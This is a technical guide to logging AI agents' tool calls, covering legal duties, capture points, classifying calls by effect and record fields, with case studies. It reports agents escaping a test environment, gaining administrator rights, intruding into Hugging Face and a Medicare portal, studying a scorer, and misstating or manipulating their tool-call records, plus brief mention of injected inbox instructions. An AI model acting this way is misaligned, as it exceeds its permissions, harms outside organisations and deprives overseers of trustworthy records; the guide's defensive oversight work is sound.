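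Standards are voluntary, but following one can bring a legal benefit. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An ISO standard does not create this presumption on its own.

### Guidance on single tool calls

The clearest advice about individual calls comes from a report on agents by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). It is a companion to the Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They advise developers to log inputs, tool invocations, parameters (called arguments in this reference), outputs and outcomes. They also want developers to log reasoning traces, including plans that the agent rejected, and to give users an interface where they can inspect what the agent did for them.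 The company that deploys the agent should adapt the logging to its own setting and protect the log. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent.

The list already includes outputs, so "outcomes" may mean the actual change in the outside system. But Bengio and colleagues don't define the word, and a developer could take it to mean a status such as "success". They also describe regulators and standards bodies as converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. That may be a fair description of where policy is heading, but of these three properties, Article 12 explicitly requires only automatic recording.

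Bengio and colleagues cite similarly broad Chinese guidance. Under the AI safety framework from TC260, a national committee for cybersecurity standards, operators of large-model services should log system and user activities. Google's approach to agent security is more specific about what to log, listing tool invocations, parameters and outputs. Google also warns that attackers may target the logs because of what they contain.

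In the United States, the standards institute NIST is working on agent identity and logging, but its guidance doesn't by itself bind private companies. NIST has asked for information on agent security and plans a series of reports on security controls for AI systems. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, includes a logging requirement. Companies have to meet it only if they want the certificate or have promised it to a customer or insurer.

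Advice on permissions can also leave out what a log needs. Surapani and colleagues treat each tool call, whether it reads or writes, as needing its own authorisation and audit record. They describe a call in seven parts: the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the delegated permission, the time and session, and evidence of where the request came from. These are enough to judge whether the agent was allowed to make the call, but they don't include the result or the change of state. A shop that logged only these parts couldn't tell whether it had issued a refund once or twice.

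The table separates binding duties from advice. It leaves out OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for traces that defines field names for tool calls, because the standard isn't a legal requirement.

| Source | Binding? | Arguments, results and effects | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12, most high-risk systems | Yes, from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Names none of them; events relevant to three purposes | Set by Articles 19 and 26(6) |
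| AI Act, Article 12(3), remote biometric identification | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Input data behind a match; no effects | Set by Articles 19 and 26(6) |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Yes, from the same dates as Article 12 | No list of contents | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| GDPR | Yes, already | Personal data only as far as the purpose requires | No longer than necessary; erasure on request, with exceptions |
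| ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 | No; drafts in June 2026 | Event logging in general; no fields in the scope of ISO/IEC 24970 | None in the scope of ISO/IEC 24970 |
| Singapore Consensus | No | Parameters, outputs and undefined "outcomes" | No period |

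## Choosing where to record the call

Laws and guidance on logging generally don't specify where in the system a log entry should come from. A developer can choose among five capture points, or places where software records a call: the model provider's transcript, the harness, a gateway between the harness and the tools, the operating system of the machine where the tools run, and the affected service's own log. The choice limits what an entry can contain and determines who could change it afterwards.

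### From the model to the affected service

The model provider receives the conversation each time the harness asks for the next step, so its transcript contains the calls as the model proposed them and the results that the harness sent back. For tools that run on the provider's own servers, this may be the only record. For other tools, the transcript depends on what the harness reports. It may not show a supervisor's correction to a call, and it doesn't show requests that a network library repeats. The provider could alter the transcript, and anyone who controls the harness could in effect do the same by sending false results, because the provider can't check them. The shop also depends on the provider to keep the transcript and hand it over.

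The harness handles the proposal, any approval, the executed call and the result, so it is the natural place for the main log. A developer could instead write logging code for each tool separately, but could easily forget one. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) criticises current agent frameworks for applying logging inconsistently, and proposes writing the recording code once and wrapping it around every action, so that the code runs before and after the action and whenever the action ends in an error. Anthropic's hooks can do a similar job.

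Yu's sample code also shows two mistakes that are easy to make. First, the entry it saves before an action includes the time, session and function name but omits the arguments, which the design says to log. Second, in an example with several wrappers around one call, the authorisation check comes first and the audit trail last. A call that the check refuses may never reach the audit trail, so the check would have to write its own entry.

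The harness's log contains the text that the tool returned, but not what the tool did to produce it. The developer can alter this log, and the agent may be able to as well if its tools run on the same machine and with the same permissions as the harness. For example, a shell command that can edit the shop's files can also edit a log file stored beside them.

A gateway is a server that receives tool calls from the harness and passes them on. One gateway can serve agents from different teams, which gives a company a single log format and location. It records every request that reaches it, including a network library's retries, which the harness's hooks may count as a single call. It does not record proposed calls that the harness refused or calls to tools that bypass it, such as a shell on the agent's own machine.

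The people who run the gateway can alter its log, but an agent normally can't unless it takes over the gateway. OpenAI describes such a case in its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident. Agents in its test environment had to fetch software packages through an internal service instead of contacting public sources directly. In June, some of them gained administrator rights over that service. An investigator would need other evidence before relying on a log from a compromised gateway.

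The operating system is a useful capture point when tools run on a machine that the company controls. A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to start another program, open a file or connect to a network. Tracing software can record these requests whichever program makes them, so the trace includes actions that don't appear in a script's output. However, it may show that a process wrote to a file at 14:02 without showing which customer's request led to this. Most network connections are encrypted, so the trace usually shows where data went but not what it contained.

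An administrator of the machine can switch tracing off or delete its records. This is a risk with agents as well as dishonest employees, because in July OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights on a machine that hosted one of their isolated test environments. The tracing software should therefore send its records to another machine immediately.

The affected service's own log is closest to the change of state. The payment service has an entry for each refund, whether the request came from the agent, a network library's automatic retry or an employee. It has no entry for a request that never reached it, and its entries don't show why the agent wanted the refund or who approved it. The shop normally can't alter this log, which makes it good evidence in a dispute with a customer, but the shop needs the service's cooperation to read all of it.

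A service's log is less useful if several agents share an account. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the package service, so the credential alone couldn't show which agent had made a request. The shop can avoid this by giving each agent its own credential. (Matching single calls with a service's records is a later topic, as is screen recording for agents that click through web pages.)

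### One shell command

Suppose the shop's agent closes the books each evening by running a single command, `python3 close_day.py`. The script, which an employee wrote, compresses the day's orders into an archive, writes a summary, empties the list of pending returns, pays out three refunds and then prints "Done".

| Capture point | Record of the evening's work |
|---|---|
| Model provider's transcript | One proposed command and the text "Done" |
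| Harness | One executed command, its start and end times, no error, and the text "Done" |
| Gateway | Nothing, because the shell runs on the agent's own machine |
| Operating system | Three processes (the shell, Python and a compression program), changes to three files, and an encrypted connection to the payment service |
| Payment service | Three refunds, with their amounts and the credential that requested them |

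The harness's entry is correct, but it contains none of the refunds. Recording the arguments in more detail wouldn't help, since the only argument is the script's name. The harness could save a copy of the script with the entry, which would show what the script could do but not which refunds it paid that evening. Those depended on the list of pending returns, which the script has since emptied.

The operating system's fuller record still doesn't contain the amounts, but it shows that the command changed three files and contacted the payment service, so an investigator would know where to look next. With the harness's log alone, they would have no reason to connect the command with refunds.

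### Joining the harness's view to the operating system's

The two records are most useful together, because one contains the task and the other contains what the machine did. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that combines them using eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small programs run inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs.

AgentSight intercepts the agent's encrypted traffic with the model, which contains the proposed calls, and records events in the kernel, such as new processes. It links the two streams using clues such as which process started which and how close together events occurred, and a second language model helps interpret the result. For the shop's script, this could connect the three file changes to the command the model proposed. Zheng and colleagues report an overhead of less than 3 percent, which would add less than 18 seconds to a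 ten-minute task.

AgentSight works from outside the agent's code, so a company can use it with a harness it didn't write. But it infers the links between commands and changes from timing and the chain of processes. If an agent runs two commands at the same moment and both hand work to a program that was already running, neither shows which command caused which change. The company should therefore keep the raw events as well as the inferred links. It can limit the number of events by recording only the processes that descend from the harness, the files they change and the connections they open.

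### TRACE

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) takes a simpler approach with TRACE, a framework for experiments on how an agent's tools, instructions and stored memories affect its behaviour. In one experiment, six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 runs, always with the same search results. When the agent had a stored memory that the user preferred a certain publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. Nobody could have traced this to the memory from the agent's answers alone, without knowing what the model had received.

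TRACE adds a logging extension to Pi, an open-source harness, and doesn't expose it to the agent. The log contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the full text assembled before each model call, the request as the harness sent it to the provider, and every tool definition and tool call. It also records which memories the harness selected and how the harness inserted them.

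Unlike an ordinary harness log, the extension also records changes to files in the agent's workspace, the folder where it works. Each run starts in its own process with a fresh temporary workspace, which makes it easier to attribute a changed file to the right run. If the shop's script ran in such a workspace, the record would show the new summary and the emptied list, even though the tool's output was only "Done". The data Hagar lists don't include changes outside the workspace, the processes a script starts or its network connections, so the three refunds would still be missing.

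Hiding the extension makes the agent less likely to react to being watched, which matters in an experiment, but it doesn't necessarily protect the log. Pi's standard tools include one that runs shell commands, so an agent that searched the disk might find the log files unless the operator stored them somewhere it had no permission to access.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to work out what a large number of agents had done inside its systems without access to their harness or the model provider's transcripts. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Hugging Face didn't know this when it announced the intrusion on 16 July.

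The investigators' two main sources were the agents' logs and Hugging Face's own platform logs. The agents had used a code sandbox belonging to another company's customer as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from just under four and a half days and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. They matched the actions to shell commands and compared them with the platform logs. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives a detailed account, and Schneier (2026) reprints its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

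Each source made up for a weakness in the other. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed, so a list of attempted commands would have greatly exaggerated the damage. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the timeline, told Forlini that every destructive request the agent sent to the cloud systems included an option that made the system only simulate the operation. A log of operation names without their arguments would therefore have contained deletions that never took place.

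Because the log had so many entries, Hugging Face used its own agents to read it, rebuild the timeline, list the affected credentials and separate real effects from decoys (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The first attempt failed because commercial models refused to process the material, which was full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines, so the credentials in the log never left its systems. A company that plans to analyse its logs this way should test a model on similar material before it needs one.

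### What the investigators could not recover

Hugging Face retrieved only some of the agents' logs from the sandbox and could decipher most, but not all, of the encrypted material. Its announcement on 16 July described the log as "the full attacker action log", but the later timeline covers only the actions the company could recover. The log's action coverage is therefore unknown, because Hugging Face doesn't know how many actions took place in total.

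Outsiders later found more traces, but these still don't give a total. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September, rebuilt more than 80,000 pieces of attack code from public web links. Hugging Face hadn't known about that list of links, but told the researchers that the contents duplicated material it already had. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports a security company's findings about 544 files that the agents had left in two public repositories. The company retrieved 510 of them. Their upload times cover less than nine of the campaign's roughly 108 hours. These collections can show that a particular action happened, but a piece of code isn't the same as an action, and comparing the counts can't show how much of the agents' activity Hugging Face's log captured.

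Some questions could be answered only from OpenAI's records. Hugging Face's timeline did not name the package service through which the agents had reached the internet, and Forlini notes that readers learned which product it was only from OpenAI. The agents' aims were also hard to judge from outside. Hugging Face believed that they wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had access to more than a thousand of OpenAI's transcripts, which include the agents' reasoning. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's automatic scorer worked, and that about 700 had taken part.

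OpenAI and Hugging Face realised they were investigating the same incident because identical details appeared in both sets of records. On 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and the same outside account. Investigators would find such a link much faster if both logs were designed to record a shared identifier.

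### The monitoring that OpenAI added

OpenAI had received several warnings, all from monitoring its infrastructure. An alert on 27 June led responders to one of the hacking tests, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. Another came on 5 July after the package service had failed, and the one that led to the discovery came on 19 July. OpenAI also had software that monitored its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, but this had focused more on employees' use of coding agents than on research tests.

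The changes OpenAI announced cover several capture points. OpenAI is introducing a common monitoring standard for its research systems, which includes network activity and the use of access rights. It is also adding sensors on the machines to detect unusual processes and attempts to gain more permissions. It has extended its chain-of-thought monitoring, which examines the reasoning and the tool calls, to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools.

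OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something. The most serious alerts go to someone on call at any hour, and if the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that its present chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate itself, and it already understood the incident when it improved the monitors. The June alert also shows that people may not act even when the record is good.

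### Why one record is not enough

An agent's own transcript can misstate what ran, which is the fact an investigator most needs from it. Wijk and colleagues found such misstatements in the tool-call records of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. They examined agents that had used an unauthorised message board during the incident, so the figure is weak evidence of how common this is among ordinary agents.

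OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This appears to conflict with the finding by Wijk and colleagues, unless they and OpenAI's monitors were reading different records. The disagreement is a good reason for anyone designing a log to have other evidence of what ran. If the operating system also recorded the commands from outside the agent's environment, an investigator could compare the two records.

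Any call with serious consequences therefore needs a second capture point that is independent of the first, so that one fault or one person can't easily spoil both records. Two log files written by the same harness aren't independent. A trace from the operating system is independent only while the agent can't gain control of the tracing software or the place where the trace is stored. OpenAI similarly says that security controls should overlap without depending on one another.

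For the refund, the obvious choice is to keep both the harness's log and the payment service's log. For `close_day.py`, the shop would do best with three records: the harness's log, a trace sent straight to another machine, and the payment service's log. For a harmless order lookup, the harness's log is enough. Tools that run on the model provider's servers are harder to cover, because the shop may have no access to the machine. It could ask the provider for a separate log, or use such tools only for work that changes nothing important.

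A second record takes up storage and may contain personal data, for instance in file names. Somebody also has to investigate mismatches between the two records, and many will be harmless, such as clocks that differ by a few seconds. Even when the records match, both can be incomplete. If an agent starts a script on a remote machine that neither capture point covers, both logs can omit everything the script did there.

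## Telling read-only calls from calls that change something

The shop wants a short log entry for an order lookup and a full entry with a second capture point for a refund, so the harness has to sort calls by their consequences, preferably before they run.

### Three classes of call

A read-only call fetches information and changes nothing outside the agent. A reversible change is one the operator can undo with the tools available, such as editing a customer's phone number in the shop's own database. An irreversible change is one the operator can't undo, such as sending an e-mail.

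Almost no call is strictly read-only, because even opening a web page usually adds a line to the server's access log. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) ran into this problem in *CAREFUL-Bench* when they sorted the 128 functions of eight simulated services by running each one and comparing the service's state before and after. One function looks up the price of a flight and also stores the quote, which the booking function later uses. They left the stored quote out of the comparison, along with random-number generators and a clock. An operator has to make similar exceptions and should write them down so that an auditor can challenge them.

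Kovalenko and Redchych found through testing that 79 functions only read and 49 changed something. They asked two people and two language models which of the 49 were destructive, defined as reaching other people or being impossible to undo. Agreement was good, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75 (1 is full agreement, 0 is what chance would produce). The annotators disagreed about overwriting a file, removing an empty folder and filing a support ticket. To be cautious, Kovalenko and Redchych counted a function as destructive if any annotator did, which gave 24 destructive functions.

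Whether a call adds, edits or deletes data is a poor guide to how it should be classed. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) classes sending an e-mail as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though sending only adds a message to the mailbox.

### Why reversibility depends on the system and the clock

Suppose that the shop's systems offer these ways to undo a call:

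| Call | How the shop can undo it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a product photo | Restore it from the bin | 30 days |
| Refund 40 dollars | Cancel the pending refund | 1 hour |
| Send the confirmation | Stop it in the outgoing queue | 30 seconds |
| Change a customer note | Restore the old text from the log | As long as the log keeps the old text |

With a different file store, deleting the photo might be irreversible from the start. The change to the note is reversible only because the log contains the old text, so logging less can move a call into a more serious class.

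Whether a call can be reversed also depends on the terms of the transaction. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. It has overspent, so it cancels the hotel. Both calls were bookings, but only the hotel booking was reversible because the flight was non-refundable. In another of their examples, a company successfully withdraws an offer, but this doesn't undo what a supplier has already done in response to it.

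The time limit also has to be long enough for someone to notice the mistake. The customer with the double refund complained after two days, but the shop could cancel a refund only within one hour. The shop should therefore treat refunds as irreversible and prepare for them as it would for any other irreversible call (covered in a later section). For calls with a longer window, the log entry can include the deadline for undoing the change.

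### The Model Context Protocol's four hints

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools. A program called a server offers the tools, and the application that calls them acts as the client. A server can attach annotations to each tool, including four yes-or-no hints about its behaviour. A blog post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project gives their meanings and defaults:

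| Hint | Question it answers | Value if the server leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | If it changes something, is the change destructive and not merely an addition? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside parties or systems? | Yes |

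A client should therefore assume that a tool without annotations may make destructive changes. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites the latest revision of the specification, from July 2026, and also describes an unannotated tool as destructive by default.

The hints don't match the three classes exactly. The protocol contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and an e-mail or a refund only adds something. A server's developer could honestly set `destructiveHint` to false for the shop's refund tool, although the shop can't get the money back. The post advises developers to use that setting for additive operations.

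`idempotentHint` doesn't indicate whether a call can be undone either. Deleting a file is idempotent, as Trofimov and Novikov point out, because doing it twice leaves the same state as doing it once, but the file is still gone.

Clients also can't rely on hints from a server they have no reason to trust, because the protocol doesn't stop a server from declaring a tool read-only when it deletes the user's files. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for developers, says that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review what use a client could make of a flag it can't trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and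 let each client decide how much weight to give it.

The shop should therefore rely on hints from its own servers and use an unknown server's hints only to make a label more serious. The harness can accept an unknown server's claim that a tool is destructive at little risk, but it should wait for better evidence before accepting that a tool is read-only.

Even an accurate hint can go out of date. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that half of those with several versions had changed what they advertise, two in five of them silently. The log should therefore include the hints as the client received them at the time, or a hash of the whole tool definition, separately from the harness's own label.

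### How accurate the hints are

Most research has counted how often hints are present, which is easier than checking whether they are true. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from the official MCP registry and got 195 to run. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8 percent had no annotations. Among the servers that ran, 72 annotated all their tools and 122 annotated none.

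Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on servers reachable over the internet and found that 26 percent had no hints. One publisher had supplied 45 percent of the tools, all with the four hints filled in, and without that publisher the share with no hints was 47.2 percent. The researchers never called a tool, so their figures don't show whether any hint was correct.

Yao and colleagues come closest to measuring how accurate the annotations are, although they were studying whether people get to approve dangerous calls. They took 1,000 code repositories from the registry and had language models read the code of a sample of tools that looked destructive. The models judged 269 tools to be destructive, and two people checked part of the sample. The researchers then calculated what would happen if every application asked the user before running any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive.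 In 5.4 percent of the pairings of an application with a destructive tool, the call would still run without approval because the tool's annotations marked it as safe. Including destructive tools that the first search had missed raised the share to at least 10.6 percent.

Roughly 5% to 10% of destructive tools, possibly more, therefore carry a reassuring label. Developers may have chosen some of these labels honestly. Yao and colleagues count sending messages as destructive, but a developer who follows the protocol's wording could call it an addition. The people who checked part of the sample also considered a few of the "destructive" actions reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The study doesn't measure how many harmless tools carry alarming labels, so nobody can calculate the labels' overall accuracy from it.

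Written descriptions can also misstate what a tool does. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that clients check whether tools match their descriptions before offering them to a model, and disable or avoid those that do not.

### HTTP methods, SQL statements and shell commands

A harness can also look at the request itself. Many tools send web requests over HTTP, and each request has a method. The HTTP standard defines GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE as safe, meaning that the client isn't asking for any change. It also defines these four, plus PUT and DELETE, as idempotent, meaning that sending the same request several times has the same intended effect as sending it once. POST and PATCH are neither safe nor idempotent by definition.

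Some web services ignore these conventions. A poorly designed system might cancel an order when someone opens a link, which sends a GET request. Many services accept long search queries by POST, so a harness that went by the method alone would mistake those searches for changes.

In SQL, the language of most business databases, SELECT normally reads, while INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE and DROP change something. But the first word of a statement doesn't reliably show whether it changes anything. In the PostgreSQL database, a SELECT can call a function that deletes rows, and a statement that begins with WITH can contain a DELETE. EXPLAIN only describes how the database would run a statement, but EXPLAIN ANALYZE also runs it.

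Letting the database enforce the distinction is safer. The shop can give the agent a second, read-only database account and send every supposed query through it. If a query contains a DELETE, the database rejects it. The shop would still have to check for stored functions that run with their owner's permissions, because these can write even when the caller can't.

Shell commands are the hardest to classify. `cat orders.txt` displays a file, but `cat orders.txt > backup.txt` overwrites `backup.txt`. `find` searches for files, but with `-delete` it also deletes them. A parser has to identify each program in a command, its options, and where the output goes. Even then, parsing `python3 close_day.py` doesn't show what it changes, because the code that makes the changes is in the script.

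Relying on tool names can miss many tools that change something. The first search by Yao and colleagues looked for verbs such as "delete", "send" and "transfer" in tool names, along with warnings in descriptions, annotations and confirmation steps in the code. In 40 repositories that they then checked in full, it flagged only 54 of 319 destructive tools. It did not find 131 of the others, often because the code registered them in an unusual way, and it found the remaining 134 but did not flag them.

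### Labelling the call instead of the tool

MCP's hints apply to the whole tool, so a shell tool has the same hints for `ls`, which lists files, and `rm`, which deletes them. If the operator labels the tool read-only, the log will show deletions as read-only. Labeling it irreversible means every file listing is handled as irreversible too, and reviewers will soon stop taking the label seriously.

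Even a simple command can behave differently depending on its argument. In the tests by Kovalenko and Redchych, repeating `cd` with the name of a subfolder had no further effect, but repeating `cd ..` moved up another level each time. MCP's maintainers are considering whether servers should evaluate some annotations at the time of the call. Until they do, the harness has to classify each call itself:

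1. Look up the tool in a list that the operator maintains. If the tool can only read, whatever its arguments, label the call read-only.
2. If the tool accepts a command, a query or a web request, classify the arguments.
3. If the call has several parts, give it the most serious class among them.
4. If no rule settles the matter, count the call as a change.
5. After the call, compare the label with whatever effects the operator can observe (a later section covers how), and correct it if something changed.

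The fourth step labels `python3 close_day.py` a "change". Once the payment service's records show that the script issued refunds, the label becomes "irreversible", and the operator can add a rule for the next evening. The entry should keep the original label beside the new one, with the time and reason for the correction. Otherwise an investigator would see an irreversible call that ran without approval and wouldn't know that the harness had first labelled it an ordinary change.

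The harness shouldn't relabel a tool as read-only just because nobody saw it change anything. The change may have happened later, or in a system nobody was watching. One function in the simulated services always returned an error, and Kovalenko and Redchych classed it as a read because its 82 failed calls changed nothing. That was reasonable because they could compare the simulator's whole state. The shop can't see all of the payment service's state, so it should leave such a tool in the "change" class.

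Relying on the agent's model to judge which calls change something is unlikely to be enough. Kovalenko and Redchych added effect hints to the function descriptions and measured no change in the behaviour of any of the eight models they tried.

### Ten missed changes in 10,000 calls

Suppose the shop's agent makes 10,000 calls: 500 change something and 9,500 only read. The harness's classifier correctly labels 98 percent of the changes and wrongly labels 2 percent of the reads as changes.

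| | Really a change | Really a read | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a change | 490 | 190 | 680 |
| Labelled as a read | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The classifier is right 98 percent of the time, but 28 percent of the calls it labels as changes are reads. Overall accuracy is misleading here because a classifier that labelled every call as a read would be right 95 percent of the time and miss all 500 changes.

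Missing a change is much worse than raising a false alarm. With the entry sizes from earlier, a false alarm means saving 20 KB instead of 500 bytes, so the 190 false alarms add about 3.7 MB. If a change is missed, the log has no record of the state before and after it, and nobody can collect that record later.

This gives a rule for calls that the harness can't classify. Let *p* be the probability that such a call changes something, *m* the cost of missing a change and *f* the cost of a false alarm. Counting the call as a change is the cheaper choice on average when

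*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *f*, or equivalently *m*/*f* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

If unknown calls change something as often as the others, *p* is 0.05 and the right-hand side is 19. Unknown calls should then count as changes if missing a change does more than 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. That condition is easy to meet when a false alarm takes up 20 KB and the missed change might be a refund. In practice *p* is probably higher, because plain reads are the easiest calls to recognise. If *p* is 0.2, the threshold falls to 4.

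The same reasoning supports a more cautious classifier. If the shop adjusted it so that it caught 99.8 percent of changes but mislabelled 10 percent of reads, it would miss one change and raise 950 false alarms, which would take up less than 19 MB.

False alarms matter more when each one interrupts a person. Under the cautious rule that Yao and colleagues tested, the share of cases in which applications would ask the user about a tool that only looked destructive rose from 32.5 to 82.6 percent. People who have to approve that many harmless calls may stop reading the requests. The shop can use a low threshold for detailed logging and a higher one for approvals.

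Finding the missed changes is harder than counting the false alarms. A supervisor who checked 200 random calls from the 9,320 labelled as reads would have only about a one in five chance of finding any of the ten missed changes. The shop would learn more by checking whether changes in the affected systems have matching entries in the log.

### The files on the Medicare portal

Reads make up 95 percent of the calls in this example, but if the shop left every call labelled as a read out of the log, the ten missed changes would have no entries at all instead of short ones. Reads can also explain later changes. As Surapani and colleagues note, an agent may find hostile instructions when it reads an inbox, and without a record of that read, nobody could tell why it then sent money to a stranger.

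Some incidents consist almost entirely of reads. For example, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), this happened on 19 June 2026, Australian time, and OpenAI had found it by 12 August, when it was reviewing past runs. The agent also created a small test file. A log that covered only changes might have recorded that file's creation, but it would have omitted the files the agent opened, which were the main concern.

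Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government's systems hadn't detected the breach, and that the government learned of it only when OpenAI notified it on 10 September. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Outsiders can check that claim only if somebody recorded what the agent read.

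Almost eight weeks passed between the breach and its discovery. If OpenAI had kept no record of reads, or had deleted it after 14 days, the review would have had much less evidence.

The affected system often has no record of reads either, because large cloud providers leave much of this logging off by default. CloudTrail, Amazon's audit log, normally records management events, such as the creation of a storage area, but not data events, such as opening a file stored there. Google Cloud always records administrative changes, but for most of its services customers have to turn on data access logs themselves. Providers leave these logs off because data access produces far more entries and customers pay to store them.

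These defaults also omit some calls that change data. In both systems, uploading or deleting a stored file usually counts as data access, so an agent could delete a customer's documents without leaving an entry in the default audit log. A company that gives an agent access to cloud storage should turn on data logging for the areas the agent can reach, starting with those that hold sensitive data.

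The harness's own log can keep its short entries for reads, but each one needs at least the name of the file or record the agent opened. An entry with only "read succeeded" couldn't have shown which Medicare files were involved.

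## Recording the arguments and the returned output

A short entry may be enough for a harmless read, but the record of a refund should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct the whole call.

### The fields of a record

| Field | Contents | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Call ID | Identifier of the proposed call | To match the call with its result |
| Parent step | The run, and the model response that proposed the call | To connect the refund with the customer's request |
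| Tool name and version | The tool as it stood at the time | To interpret the arguments |
| Proposed arguments | The values that the model wrote | To find out what the model wanted |
| Executed arguments | The values that the harness sent | To find out what the tool received |
| Start and end times | When the harness sent the request and got the reply | To put overlapping calls in order |
| Status | How the call ended, as far as the harness knows | To see which calls need checking |
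| Result | The tool's output, and the version the model received | To judge the model's next step |
| Error | Type and message | To tell a refusal from a lost reply |
| Retry number | 0 for the first attempt, 1 for the first repeat | To count the requests |

The version matters because the same arguments can mean different things in different versions of a tool. Suppose version 2.3 of the shop's refund tool took the amount in cents and version 2.4 takes it in dollars. Without the version, an entry with an amount of 40 could describe a refund of 40 cents or 40 dollars. If a tool has no version number, the harness can save a hash of its definition, although that hash stays the same when a developer changes only the tool's code.

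A complete record of the 40-dollar refund could look like this:

```json
{
  "format": "shop-call-record/1",
  "run_id": "run_5512",
  "parent_step": "response_2",
  "call_id": "call_7Qm2",
  "retry": 0,
  "tool": { "name": "refund_payment", "version": "2.4.1" },
  "proposed_at": "2026-10-05T09:14:06.870Z",
  "arguments_proposed": { "order": "A-1042", "amount": 40 },
  "arguments_executed": { "order": "A-1042", "amount": 40,
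                          "currency": "USD" },
  "argument_changes": [
    { "field": "currency", "source": "harness default" }
  ],
  "approval": null,
  "started_at": "2026-10-05T09:14:07.212Z",
  "ended_at": "2026-10-05T09:14:09.012Z",
  "status": "accepted",
  "result_returned": { "refund": "re_3391", "state": "pending" },
  "result_shown": "identical",
  "error": null
}
```

The model didn't give a currency, so the harness filled in US dollars, and the record contains both versions of the arguments. The shop requires approval only for refunds above 100 dollars, so nobody approved this one. The harness writes `null` for the approval instead of leaving the field out, because a missing field could also mean that the log never records approvals.

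The separate `proposed_at` time distinguishes waiting time from running time. If a supervisor takes 20 minutes to approve a call, the delay falls between `proposed_at` and `started_at`, so readers won't attribute it to the payment service. The status is "accepted" because the refund was still pending when the payment service replied.

### OpenTelemetry's names for these fields

The shop could invent all its field names, but other companies' software wouldn't recognise them. OpenTelemetry, the open standard for traces, has agreed names and meanings for such fields, known as semantic conventions. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a tool's execution has its own span, called `execute_tool` followed by the name of the tool. The shop's fields correspond to the conventions roughly as follows:

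| Shop's field | Place in an OpenTelemetry trace | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Call ID | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Recommended if available |
| Parent step | The span that encloses the tool span | Yes, but see below |
| Tool name | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended |
| Tool version | No field | No |
| Proposed arguments | The model's reply, in `gen_ai.output.messages` | No, opt-in |
| Executed arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | No, opt-in |
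| Start and end times | The span's own times | Yes |
| Status and error | The span's status and `error.type` | Error type required after an error |
| Returned result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No, opt-in |
| Result shown to the model | The next request to the model, in `gen_ai.input.messages` | No, opt-in |
| Retry number | No field | No |

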